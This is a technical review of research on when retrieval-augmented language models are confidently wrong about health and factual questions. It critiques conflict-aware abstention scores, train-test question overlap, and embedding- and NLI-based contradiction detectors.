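For yes/no answers, confidence, entropy and margin all give the same ranking, so together they contain no more information than any one of them. A regression can still benefit from using all three, because they are different functions of the same quantity and a weighted sum of them can rise and then fall. This lets the detector treat moderately confident answers, for example, as riskier than both hesitant and very confident ones. But when a model's confidence is nearly always above 0.99, there are few such differences to use, so most of the improvement from 0.478 to 0.718 probably comes from the embeddings. Training one detector on only the three uncertainty signals and another on only the embeddings would test this.

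Kumaran and colleagues found that embeddings added little to confidence in predicting when a model would abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and fitted a logistic regression to predict when the model would choose it. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the strongest embedding component. The embeddings alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.017, compared with 0.106 for confidence, where 0 means no improvement over a constant.

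The comparison with the health detector is loose, because Kumaran and colleagues predicted when a model declines to answer, not when it is wrong. They also reduced each question's embedding to ten numbers and used no documents. Confidence was a much better guide in their study, separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so other inputs had less to add. Embeddings may also have mattered so much more for health questions because the 920 health items repeat 81 questions, whereas the 1,000 factual questions were separate items.

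### The same questions in training and testing

Han and colleagues describe an 80/20 split but do not say whether they kept all the items for each question together. If they assigned items at random, almost every test item would share its question with a training item. A test item's question is new to the detector only if all the other items with that question are also in the test set. For a question with eleven items, the chance of this is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. Some questions have fewer items, but a question adds the most unseen test items, on average, when it has only one item. On average, then, at least 91% of the test items (1 − 81/920) would share a question with the training set.

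The detector could then learn which questions a model tends to get wrong without learning anything about evidence. Items with the same question have identical question embeddings, and a weighted sum over several hundred numbers can give 81 different embeddings practically any 81 scores. The regression can therefore store a separate error rate for each question. Leaving out the question embedding would not prevent this, because a page's topic, such as duct tape and warts, also identifies the question.

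The six models were wrong from memory on an average of 17.6% of the items. In the incorrect-only condition, the page matches the model's mistake on these items, so the model will presumably stay wrong each time the question comes up. Since 57.5% of all answers in this condition are wrong, these items would account for about 31% of the errors and none of the correct answers. If a detector only recognized these questions and gave all other answers the same score, its AUROC would be 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.65.

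That is more than two thirds of the way from chance to the reported 0.718, and a detector that stored the error rate of every question would do better still. The estimate assumes that a false page never leads a model to abandon a mistake that the page supports, which is probably close to true but not exactly. A detector might therefore score about 0.72 even if it had learned nothing that applies to a new question, though the estimate does not establish that this detector worked that way.

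Splitting the data by question would settle the matter. A 20% test set would contain about 16 of the 81 questions, and the result would depend heavily on which 16, so it would be better to rotate the split until the detector has been tested on every question once. A detector that receives only the identity of the question would be a useful control. If it reached about 0.72 on a random split, the documents would be adding little. Han and colleagues link to their source code, which should show how they divided the items.

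A detector that recognizes questions from its training data would be somewhat useful to a service that receives the same questions repeatedly. However, training it requires the correct answers to those questions, and a service that has them could give them directly. For questions whose answers nobody has checked, the present evidence does not settle whether the detector predicts errors better than confidence does.

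### How far output signals go without the text

If the embeddings don't help with new questions, a system would have to rely on signals in the model's output. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well such signals identify confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions, without retrieved documents. They tested the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the post-trained version, which has also learned to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and the model gave its words an average probability of at least 0.95.

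Post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. The largest increase was for Qwen3-8B, from 50 to 1,768. This is partly because post-trained models are nearly certain more often, including when they are right. For a system that answers whenever confidence passes a threshold, the share of near-certain answers that are wrong is more relevant. For Qwen3-8B, that share still rose about tenfold, from 2.6% to 25.6%.

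The team also compared the released intermediate versions of one Llama model. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferred and rejected answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

All six models in the health experiment had been through post-training, which may partly explain why their confidence stayed so high whatever they read. Running the base versions on the same pages would test this. The prompt format may also contribute. Han and colleagues used chat formatting wherever a model supported it, and when Huang and colleagues removed chat formatting from their own prompts, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B and from 637 to 108 for a Llama model.

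To see which signals could separate confident errors from confident correct answers, Huang and colleagues compared 500 of each for two post-trained models:

| Signal | Mistral-7B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy over the whole vocabulary | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |

Asking the models repeatedly was nearly useless because they tended to give the same false answer each time. The team then ranked all the near-certain answers and withheld the least certain fifth. At this 80% coverage, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen-8B. Perfect ranking would have brought both above 92%.

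The gains look a little better in absolute numbers. For Mistral-7B, the system withheld about 1,107 answers, of which roughly 420 were wrong and 690 were right. This removed about 30% of the errors, whereas withholding as many answers at random would have removed 20%. For Qwen-8B, the system removed about 37% of the errors.

Part of the hard ceiling that Huang and colleagues describe for such methods comes from a constraint they imposed. When they compared several defences, they required each one to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. Under that constraint, abstaining when entropy was high removed 8.3% of Mistral-7B's confident errors. A looser threshold removed 42%, but also lost about one correct answer in six. That loss would be hard to justify in a general-purpose assistant, but might be acceptable in a service that answers questions about medicines.

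These figures are probably optimistic for misleading documents. Confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent when the models had no documents, even among answers above 0.95, but not at all when they had only the incorrect page. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and nothing in the study suggests that larger models solve the problem. After post-training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 2,061 confident errors, compared with 1,768 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

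The same study found that the models' internal activations held more information about confident errors than their output did. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of versions of Mistral-7B, and from the middle layers onwards it separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.82. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the table of output signals does not cover the same versions of the model. Such a classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally do not provide.

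## Adding the detector's output to raw confidence

A service that sees only the text and the model's output probabilities has two numbers for each answer, the model's confidence and the detector's estimate of risk. Han and colleagues combine them by weighted subtraction. Their conflict-aware score is

s = (1 − α)c − αr

where c is the confidence, r is the detector's estimated probability that the answer is confidently wrong, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives plain confidence, and setting it to 1 ranks answers by the detector alone, safest first. The main results all use 0.5, which the researchers picked as a midpoint and did not tune.

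Suppose a model gives one answer with a confidence of 0.98, and the detector's risk estimate for it is 0.70. That answer's score is 0.49 − 0.35, or 0.14. Another answer has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10, so its score is 0.40 − 0.05, or 0.35. The first answer ranks higher by confidence alone, but the second ranks higher by score, and would for any α above about 0.23.

With equal weights, the detector's risk can change the score more than confidence can. When there are two possible answers, confidence can vary only between 0.5 and 1, while risk can vary between 0 and 1. Many models' confidence varies even less. Qwen3-4B's confidence averaged about 0.99 when it had only the incorrect page, so almost all the variation in its score must come from the detector.

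### Carrying a threshold from training data to test data

To decide when to abstain, the researchers needed a score threshold for each target coverage (75%, 50% and 25%). They set the thresholds on the 736 training items, but didn't use the detector's scores for items it had already been trained on. A regression with several hundred inputs can fit that many items almost perfectly. It would then give most correct answers in the training set a risk near zero, and a threshold based on those scores would be too strict for new answers.

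They therefore divided the training set into five parts and scored each part with a detector trained on the other four. For 25% coverage, they set the threshold at the score that a quarter of the training items reached. They then applied this threshold unchanged to the 184 test items.

Actual coverage can miss the target. When the models were given only the incorrect page and the target was 25%, coverage ranged from 16.8% for Phi-4 to 26.1% for Qwen3-4B. The misses could be larger in a service that receives new questions, because the training and test items here probably share most of their questions, which keeps their scores similar.

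### Gains over confidence alone

The baseline ranks answers by confidence, and the researchers tried to make it answer about as many test questions as the conflict-aware score did. These are means over the six models, with actual coverage in brackets. Gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Evidence condition | Target coverage | Conflict-aware score | Confidence alone | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
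| Incorrect-only | 75% | 47.2% (75.8%) | 40.1% (76.2%) | 7.2 |
| Incorrect-only | 50% | 60.8% (47.8%) | 40.4% (54.1%) | 20.4 |
| Incorrect-only | 25% | 72.6% (22.1%) | 39.2% (38.5%) | 33.4 |
| Incorrect-first | 75% | 79.6% (75.6%) | 75.9% (76.1%) | 3.6 |
| Incorrect-first | 50% | 88.0% (48.9%) | 77.6% (56.8%) | 10.4 |
| Incorrect-first | 25% | 94.1% (25.0%) | 79.7% (40.2%) | 14.4 |

In the incorrect-only condition, the gain was positive for every model at every target. At the 25% target, it ranged from 20.7 points for Qwen3-8B to 50.0 points for Phi-4. In the incorrect-first condition, the only loss was one point, for Qwen3.5-9B at the 75% target.

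The gains grow as coverage falls partly because there is more room for improvement. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ordering, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. The perfect ordering's selective accuracy is 100% until coverage reaches the model's overall accuracy. Beyond that point, no correct answers are left to accept, so selective accuracy equals overall accuracy divided by coverage.

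In the incorrect-only condition, about 41% of the test answers were correct, so even a perfect ranking could reach only 55% accuracy at 75% coverage. The conflict-aware score's 47% looks better against that limit than on its own. The limit rises to about 83% at 50% coverage and to 100% at 25%. At all three coverage targets, the score achieves roughly half of the possible improvement over confidence alone. In the incorrect-first condition, it achieves about a fifth of the possible improvement at 75% coverage and about 70% at 25%.

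Qwen3.5-9B gained little in the incorrect-first condition, with changes of −1.0, +1.5 and +2.5 points at the three targets. Its confidence already ranked answers better than any other model's there, with an AUROC of about 0.80. A detector is less necessary when a model's confidence score is more informative, and stronger models might resemble Qwen3.5-9B in this respect. But Qwen3.5-9B gained 29 points in the strictest incorrect-only setting, so better confidence on contradictory pairs did not protect it from a single misleading page. The experiment gives no direct evidence about models with more than 14 billion parameters.

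### Tied confidences and small samples

The strictest incorrect-only setting has the largest gain but also the largest mismatch in coverage, which is 38.5% for the baseline and 22.1% for the conflict-aware score. The mismatch was caused by ties in the baseline's confidence. For Qwen3-4B, the baseline answered 144 of the 184 questions at all three targets, presumably because those 144 answers had the same top confidence and no threshold could separate them. Qwen3-8B had a similar block of 87 answers, and Phi-4 had one of 62.

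Rounding is the likely reason. In the cholesterol example, Qwen3-8B's margin with no documents was 16.64, which is the natural logarithm of 2²⁴. The largest value below 1 that a standard 32-bit number can represent is 2⁻²⁴ away from 1, and anything closer is stored as exactly 1. A margin calculated from the rounded probabilities would also be tied, so separating these answers would require the original logits.

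The baseline answered too many questions because of the mismatch, but this did not lower its accuracy. Qwen3-4B's 144 tied answers were 34.7% accurate, and a random selection of them equal to a quarter of the test set would have had the same expected accuracy. The three models with nearly matched coverage had similar gains to the others: 33.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 35.7 for Meditron3-8B and 28.9 for Qwen3.5-9B.

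Unrounded logits might have ranked the tied answers better than chance. This is unlikely to matter with only the incorrect page, because confidence did not rank answers usefully there. It could matter in the incorrect-first condition, where confidence is informative and the baseline's coverage at the 25% target was 73.9% for Qwen3-4B and 65.8% for Qwen3-8B. The gains for those two models (20.4 and 12.9 points) are therefore less certain than the gains of 13 to 19 points for Llama, Meditron and Phi-4, whose coverage was nearly matched.

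A quarter of the test set is only 46 answers. In the strictest incorrect-only setting, Llama gave 44 answers with the conflict-aware score, 28 of them right, and 46 with the baseline, 14 of them right. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 33 points is hard to attribute to chance. Smaller gaps are less reliable. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's 2.5-point gain with the incorrect page first comes from getting 40 answers right out of 41 instead of 39.

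The repeated questions make these standard errors too small, and they may also give the detector an advantage over the baseline, which has no training. By the same reasoning as for the detector's AUROC, a detector that had learned only which questions the model gets wrong from memory would raise accuracy in the incorrect-only condition from about 41% to about 50%, and lowering coverage below 82% would not raise it further. That accuracy is slightly higher than the conflict-aware score achieves at 75% coverage, but well below the 73% it achieves at the strictest target.

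The rest of the improvement must come from something else. The detector may have learned to tell from a page whether it will change the model's answer. It may also have learned which questions the model keeps its correct answer on regardless of the page, which would not help with new questions. Running the detector with only the question's identity as input would distinguish these two explanations.

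### Comparison with answering from memory

Without any documents, the six models answered every question and were right on 82.4% of them. With only the incorrect page, their best accuracy using the conflict-aware score was 72.6%, and they answered fewer than a quarter of the questions. Answering NO to every question would have been right 73.5% of the time. With both pages present and the incorrect one first, accuracy using the score was 79.6% at 75% coverage, still lower than without documents. It was higher only at 50% coverage, where it reached 88.0%.

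Retrieval still helps when the page is correct. If a service reads one page per question, these averages imply that its accuracy falls from 91.6% towards 42.5% as the share of incorrect pages grows, and drops below the 82.4% it achieves without retrieval once about 19% of the pages are incorrect. The 2024 search-engine comparison found wrong answers in 10% to 15% of results for yes/no health questions, so reading a single page may bring only a modest benefit for small models and questions this familiar.

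The threshold results therefore show only that, when a model has read a misleading page, the conflict-aware score is much better than confidence at choosing which answers to release. Whether a service should use the score depends on how it compares with answering from memory over a realistic mix of good and bad pages, and Han and colleagues did not run that comparison. Answering from memory would do worse on questions about recent events or obscure facts, which are the main reason for adding retrieval.

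### The best possible order

A more basic objection to the score is that adding confidence and risk should not be necessary. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that for any fixed classifier and any target coverage, the best policy is to accept cases in order of their conditional risk, lowest first. When all errors are equally bad, this means accepting the answers most likely to be correct first. If cases are tied at the threshold, the policy accepts some of them at random.

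At a given coverage, a system maximizes its expected number of correct answers by accepting answers in order of their probability of being correct. Suppose it instead gives an answer with a 70% chance of being right and withholds one with an 80% chance. Swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.1. The policy can be improved this way until no such pair is left. This exchange argument does not require the classifier to be good, so it also applies to a model that has been misled.

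Confidence is already one of the detector's inputs. If the detector estimated the probability of error perfectly from its inputs, adding confidence again could only make the ranking worse. For example, if one answer has a confidence of 0.98 and a true error probability of 0.25, and another has 0.75 and 0.15, they score 0.365 and 0.30 with α at 0.5. The system would rank the first answer higher, even though it has a 75% chance of being right and the second has an 85% chance.

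A detector that reads the question and the documents can at least change the order in which questions are ranked by confidence. Recalibrating confidence usually leaves that order unchanged, so it is not an alternative. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant. With two possible answers, this divides every margin by the same number, so the ranking cannot change. When Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on small photographs in 100 categories, it improved calibration but left the distance from the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most.

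### Errors that the label leaves out

The detector predicts correctness imperfectly, partly by design. Its training label excludes errors below a confidence of 0.7, so an answer with a confidence of 0.69 is a negative example whether it is right or wrong. A detector that learned this label perfectly would give the answer a risk of zero, and the answer's score would be 0.345.

An answer with a confidence of 0.95 that is right 70% of the time has a risk of 0.30 and a score of 0.325, so the system would release the 0.69 answer before it. It would do so even if answers like the 0.69 one were right only 40% of the time, which is close to the average accuracy in the incorrect-only condition.

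A real logistic regression softens this effect because its output changes smoothly with confidence and cannot drop abruptly to zero at 0.7. The effect also depends on how many answers fall below the cut-off. Estimated from accuracy and calibration error, mean confidence when given only the incorrect page was about 0.74 for Meditron3-8B and 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B, so many of their answers could be affected. Hardly any of Qwen3-4B's answers could be affected, because its mean confidence was 0.99.

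The label may also explain an otherwise puzzling result. When Han and colleagues ranked answers by the detector alone, the gains over confidence were:

| Evidence condition | Ranking | 75% coverage | 50% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-only | Detector alone | 8.3 | 18.9 | 24.3 |
| Incorrect-only | Conflict-aware score | 7.2 | 20.4 | 33.4 |
| Incorrect-first | Detector alone | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
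| Incorrect-first | Conflict-aware score | 3.6 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

It makes sense that confidence helps in the incorrect-first condition, where it is informative on its own. Adding it to the detector's output also helped with only the incorrect page, raising the gain at 25% coverage from 24.3 to 33.4 points, even though ranking by confidence alone was slightly worse than chance.

One explanation is that the answers the detector rates as low risk include both correct answers and hesitant errors, since both have the label 0. Confidence does not help separate right from wrong answers over the whole set, but it can separate these two groups because hesitant errors have low confidence by definition. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.55 and a risk of 0.02 would be near the top of the detector's ranking. The conflict-aware score places it at 0.265, below an answer with a confidence of 0.95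 and a risk of 0.20, which scores 0.375. If this explanation is right, confidence helps partly by making a distinction that the label leaves out. Chance may also have played a part, since each model gives only about 46 answers at this coverage.

The researchers tried cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the label. With only the incorrect page, 0.6 gave the largest gains, as expected if ignoring low-confidence errors does harm. With both pages and the incorrect one first, 0.7 was best at 50% and 25% coverage, which fits that explanation less well. They did not report a cut-off of 0.5, which for yes/no answers would label practically every error as positive and make the detector an ordinary error predictor. Testing it would show whether confidence still adds anything when the label covers nearly all errors.

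The choice of α mattered little. Values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar gains in the incorrect-first condition, and every value tested gave a substantial mean gain in the incorrect-only condition. The researchers take this as a sign that 0.5 is a robust choice. That is reasonable, but for some models this stability is to be expected, because when confidence is nearly constant, any α above zero gives nearly the same order as the detector alone.

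### When a weighted sum is justified

There are problems for which a weighted sum of confidence and another signal is the optimal rule. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, study image classifiers that may receive pictures unlike anything in their training data, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The system pays one cost for misclassifying a familiar image and a separate cost for giving any answer at all to an unfamiliar one. They prove that it should abstain when

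a(1 − c) + b·L > t

where c is the true probability of the most likely label for a familiar image, and L is the ratio of how likely the image is among unfamiliar pictures to how likely it is among familiar ones. The weights a and b and the threshold t depend on the costs. The terms are added because the expected cost is itself a sum over two kinds of mistake.

Han and colleagues' score has the same form, but the theorem does not justify it. Selective accuracy counts each error once, and 1 − c and r are both meant to estimate the chance of that error. The theorem would apply only if a health service penalized answering from misleading documents even when the answer was right, and had a detector that estimated how likely the documents were to be misleading rather than the risk of a confident error.

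The image experiments also show how much the sum's performance depends on the quality of the added signal. Narasimhan and colleagues measured the average penalty for mistakes across all levels of abstention, using a classifier trained on 100 categories of small photographs. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, the penalty was 0.318 for confidence alone and 0.223 for the sum. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the same added signal detected unfamiliar images poorly, and the sum did worse than confidence alone on all eight test sets.

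A more practical argument for adding confidence is that the detector is noisy. It estimates several hundred weights from 736 examples, and its estimates could be far off for a question unlike those it was trained on. The model's own confidence does not depend on that training set. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that plain model confidence outperformed a trained calibrator, a separate model that predicts whether an answer is correct, on data from outside the calibrator's training domain. This is a good reason to keep confidence in the score when it carries some information, as it does for contradictory pairs. With a single misleading page, falling back on confidence offers little protection, because confidence is then close to chance at predicting whether the answer is correct.

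Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, use a similar score but choose its weight from data. Their system decides whether a set of passages supports a proposed answer. A small language model labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral, and a logistic regression combines the labels into P, the probability that the evidence as a whole supports the answer. The system then ranks answers by

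s = P − βu

where u is a penalty that includes entropy, missing evidence, and disagreement or outright conflict among the passages. Since the regression has already used most of these quantities to calculate P, subtracting them again involves the same duplication as in the health experiment. But the researchers set β on separate development data, so a penalty that did not help could have received a weight near zero.

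Qiu and colleagues also kept all versions of a question in the same part of the data, which rules out the overlap that makes the health results hard to interpret. On questions that require facts from several passages, the share of released answers unsupported by the evidence fell from 25.9% to 16.4% at 30% coverage. This improvement is smaller than the best in the health experiment, but the two are not directly comparable because they counted unsupported answers, not false ones.

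A pilot study by the same team shows how easily superficial features can produce high scores on a constructed dataset. The team adapted a collection of scientific claims by removing or replacing evidence. A classifier that saw only the length of the text scored 21% higher than their method, and one that saw only the overlap in wording scored 41% higher. They kept that dataset only as a cautionary example and ran the same checks on their main benchmark. Han and colleagues do not report comparable checks for the conflict detector, and a classifier given only the page length would be easy to add.

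### One regression for confidence and sufficiency

The duplication disappears if a system ranks answers directly by the output of a regression that predicts every error. Joren did this in 2024 using only the model's own rating of its answer and a yes/no judgement of whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer the question. When the text was insufficient, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, from memory or by piecing together partial information. The simpler rule of always abstaining on insufficient text would have discarded those answers.

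For the open model, Gemma 27B, the self-rating came from sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether an answer was correct. That was too expensive for the commercial models, so they were prompted for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. The sufficiency judgement came from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text, which matched human labels on 88% of 115 difficult examples.

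With p as the self-rating and S equal to 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise, the regression is

log-odds of an error = b + w₁p + w₂S

A sufficient context therefore has the same effect as a fixed increase in the self-rating. If w₁ were four times w₂, that increase would be 25 percentage points. The regression estimates the ratio of the weights from the data, whereas setting α = 0.5 fixes it in advance. Because the regression fits only three numbers, it also has little capacity to memorize questions.

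Adding the sufficiency judgement raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one passage, the gain exceeded 10 points for Gemma 27B at the most selective settings and 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. On Musique, a harder set on which Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the regression gave sufficiency a weight of zero, so the results were identical to those for the self-rating alone.

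These gains are much smaller than the 20 and 33 points in the incorrect-only health condition, but they probably better indicate how much a second signal adds in ordinary use, because the questions came with a natural mixture of adequate and inadequate text and a single regression handled both. The self-ratings were also already informative, which left less room for improvement. Two of the models were leading commercial systems of 2024, so the benefit was not limited to small open models, although much stronger systems have since replaced those two.

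However, sufficiency would help little with the health questions. Joren's definition counts text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one, because nobody knows the true answer when the system is running. A clear but mistaken page about cholesterol therefore counts as sufficient. In the incorrect-only condition, nearly every prompt would receive the same label, so the ranking would be no better than the model's self-rating.

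Contradictory pages should in principle fail, since the definition treats contradictory information as insufficient. But FLAMe could process only a limited amount of text, so the system split the documents into 1,600-token chunks (a token is a word or part of one) and accepted the whole set if any chunk was sufficient. Pages in HealthContradict average roughly 3,000 tokens, so two opposing pages would mostly fall into different chunks. The system could then judge each chunk sufficient without comparing the two pages.

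## Measuring contradiction in the documents before an answer is given

Several systems from 2026 compare the retrieved passages with each other and compute a conflict score before the model answers. Unlike training Han and colleagues' detector, computing this score does not require knowing which page is wrong, so a deployed system could use it on any question.

The health experiment suggests roughly how much even a perfect contradiction score would help. Suppose 70% of a service's questions retrieve only correct pages, 20% retrieve contradictory pages and 10% retrieve only incorrect ones. At the small models' respective average accuracies of 91.6%, 77% and 42.5%, overall accuracy would be 83.8%. If the service abstained at every contradiction, it would leave a fifth of questions unanswered and raise accuracy on the rest to 85.5%, a gain of less than two points. The gain is small because the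 models already answer most questions with contradictory pages correctly, and the prompts they do worst on contain only a misleading page, so there is no contradiction to detect.

A conflict score is therefore more promising as one of several signals than as the only reason to abstain. It also has to measure contradiction, which the simplest score probably doesn't do.

### Distance between passages

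Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, describes a system that can answer, ask the user a clarifying question or abstain. Its conflict score uses the sentence embeddings of the retrieved passages, e₁ to e_k:

Conflict = 1 − [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ sim(e_i, e_j), summed over all pairs i < j

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are at right angles. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the score is one minus the average similarity. Baidya uses the top four passages, which make six pairs. If their similarities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.65 and the conflict score is 0.35.

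The system checks this score first. If it is above 0.70, the system asks a clarifying question, even if the passages match the user's question closely and cover all its terms.

However, two passages can contradict each other and still have very similar embeddings. "Exercise lowers cholesterol" and "exercise does not lower cholesterol" share their topic and nearly all their words. Suppose the topic part of the embedding contributes 0.95 to the similarity of two matching texts, and the stance part contributes 0.05. Reversing the stance changes the similarity from 1 to 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. The conflict score would then be 0.10, far below the threshold.

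Passages about different subjects get a higher score even if they are consistent. HotpotQA, one of the four datasets Baidya used, has many questions that require facts about two subjects from two different passages. The correct action for every HotpotQA question is to answer, but the passages could be far apart.

A good search also limits how high the score can go. Let s be the average similarity between the question and the k passages. The sum of the k passage embeddings, each of length 1, then has a length of at least ks, because that is how far it extends in the direction of the question. The squared length of the same sum is k + k(k − 1) times the average similarity between passages. Combining the two gives

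Conflict ≤ k(1 − s²) / (k − 1)

With four passages, the score can exceed 0.70 only if s is below about 0.69. The system therefore cannot detect a conflict among passages that all closely match the question, whatever they claim. This happens, for example, when someone searches for exercise and cholesterol and finds two pages on exactly that subject.

The score may still help the system decide when to ask the user for clarification. If a search about when Toyota "first came" returns passages about different events in the company's history, the passages will probably be spread out, and the system can sensibly ask which event the user means. Asking would not help with the cholesterol question, because the user cannot supply the missing information.

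Baidya did not test the score separately or compare it with human judgements of contradiction. On 900 questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model, the rules that include the score raised the share of correct decisions from 34% to 38%. But those rules also check for vague questions, weak retrieval and insufficient context, and these other checks could account for the entire improvement.

Research on medicines provides more direct evidence that similar texts can contradict each other. In *Contradictions in Context*, presented at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in 2026, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,476 medicines and asked six standard questions about each, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects. They retrieved research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and looked for contradictions only between sentences with a cosine similarity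 of at least 0.75. They then gave five language models either the abstracts that contradicted the others most, those that contradicted them least, or those ranked highest by a search score, and compared the models' answers with patient leaflets from the Australian medicines regulator. They found that contradictions between highly similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent.

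Two passages with that similarity would have a conflict score of at most 0.25 under Baidya's formula. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different embedding models, and Javadi and colleagues applied their limit to sentences instead of whole passages. Their search shows that high similarity is not a sign of agreement. It does not show that most contradictions are between similar sentences, because it could not find contradictions between dissimilar ones.

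### Natural language inference

After finding similar sentences, Javadi and colleagues used natural language inference (NLI) to decide which ones disagreed. NLI is the task of judging how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. A model trained for it outputs three probabilities that add up to one: that the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Most such models process both texts together, so they can compare "lowers" in one with "does not lower" in the other, whereas a sentence embedding compresses each text separately before any comparison.

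*ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested NLI models as conflict detectors. The researchers had a language model write short texts supporting different answers to the same question, then paired texts that supported either the same answer or different ones. They tried two rules for flagging a pair. The stricter rule requires contradiction to be the most probable of the three labels, and the looser one requires only that it be more probable than entailment. They also asked GPT-4 directly whether the texts conflicted. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting pairs that the detector flags.

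| Detector | Precision, sentences | Recall, sentences | Precision, paragraphs | Recall, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller NLI model, strict rule | 96.6% | 70.2% | 98.8% | 42.5% |
| Smaller NLI model, loose rule | 95.6% | 82.3% | 98.3% | 54.8% |
| Larger NLI model, strict rule | 96.8% | 71.9% | 98.9% | 62.5% |
| Larger NLI model, loose rule | 86.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 91.8% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 71.4% |

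The detectors rarely raised false alarms, but most missed many conflicts, and the smaller NLI model missed about half when the texts were paragraphs. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences. The web pages in HealthContradict are much longer than these paragraphs, so a system would have to split them first. The GPT-4 result is too old to show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

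The same study also tested contradictory sentences with nearly identical wording, such as a pair that differed only in the name of a television contest's winner. The larger NLI model with the strict rule detected 81.9% of the conflicts in such pairs, compared with 67.2% when the texts were written independently. GPT-4 improved from 68.5% to 79.6%. The shared wording seems to make the disagreement easier to find, although the larger NLI model with the loose rule did slightly worse. By contrast, a score based on embedding distance would indicate almost perfect agreement for the same pairs.

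Splitting long documents into sentences can also make false alarms more likely. Javadi and colleagues score each pair of abstracts by the highest contradiction probability among their similar sentences, so one mistake by the NLI model is enough to flag the whole pair. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of consistent sentence pairs, and its mistakes were independent, a consistent document pair with 50 candidate sentence pairs would have a 39% chance of a false alarm.

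### Support minus contradiction

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, use NLI to decide whether to abstain. A language model first breaks a scientific claim or question into conditions that have to hold, and marks the critical ones. An NLI model then compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence. Let E be the highest entailment probability it gives for a condition, and C the highest contradiction probability, which may come from a different sentence. The margin is

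m = E − C

The system's confidence is the largest absolute margin among the critical conditions, and it abstains if this is below a threshold.

Suppose the condition is that exercise lowers cholesterol. One page supports it with a probability (E) of 0.90 and another contradicts it with a probability (C) of 0.85, so the margin is 0.05. If the search had returned only articles about how laboratories measure cholesterol, E might be 0.03 and C 0.02, for a margin of 0.01. The system would abstain in both cases, which may be reasonable, but the margin would not show the user whether the sources contradicted each other or did not address the condition. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Keeping E and C separate would solve it, since both are high in a conflict and low when evidence is missing.

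Using the largest margin can cause a worse error when there are several conditions. Suppose a claim has two critical conditions, one with the conflicting evidence above and the other with clear support, E = 0.95 and C = 0.05. The system gives contradiction priority, so if the first condition's contradiction score of 0.85 is above the threshold, it rejects the whole claim. But it reports a confidence of 0.90, which is the margin of the second condition. The rejection would then have high confidence because of evidence that supports part of the claim. Taking the confidence from the condition that decided the answer would prevent this.

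The reported results are weak evidence for the margin. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with an abstract for each, all six language models tested had a higher error rate at 80% coverage than at full coverage. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the error rate rose from 51.5% at full coverage to 56.0% at 80%, so withholding the least confident fifth of the answers removed too many correct ones. Errors must have become less common at lower coverage, because the average error rate over all coverage levels was 41.1%. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, but the same small NLI model judged the evidence in every run, so the experiment does not measure how well GPT-5.2 would recognize a contradiction.

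The other test used SciFact, a set of scientific claims labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When the researchers turned off the evidence check, the system gave a noncommittal answer to every claim and scored 100%, which is possible only if every claim tested was labelled as lacking enough information. The full system's scores also fit this explanation, because 39.5% accuracy on a single label gives the reported F1 of 0.189 when averaged over three labels. If all the claims did have that label, the full system wrongly found support or contradiction for about 60% of them, and the test contained no real conflicts.

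### Classifying pairs and referring the uncertain ones

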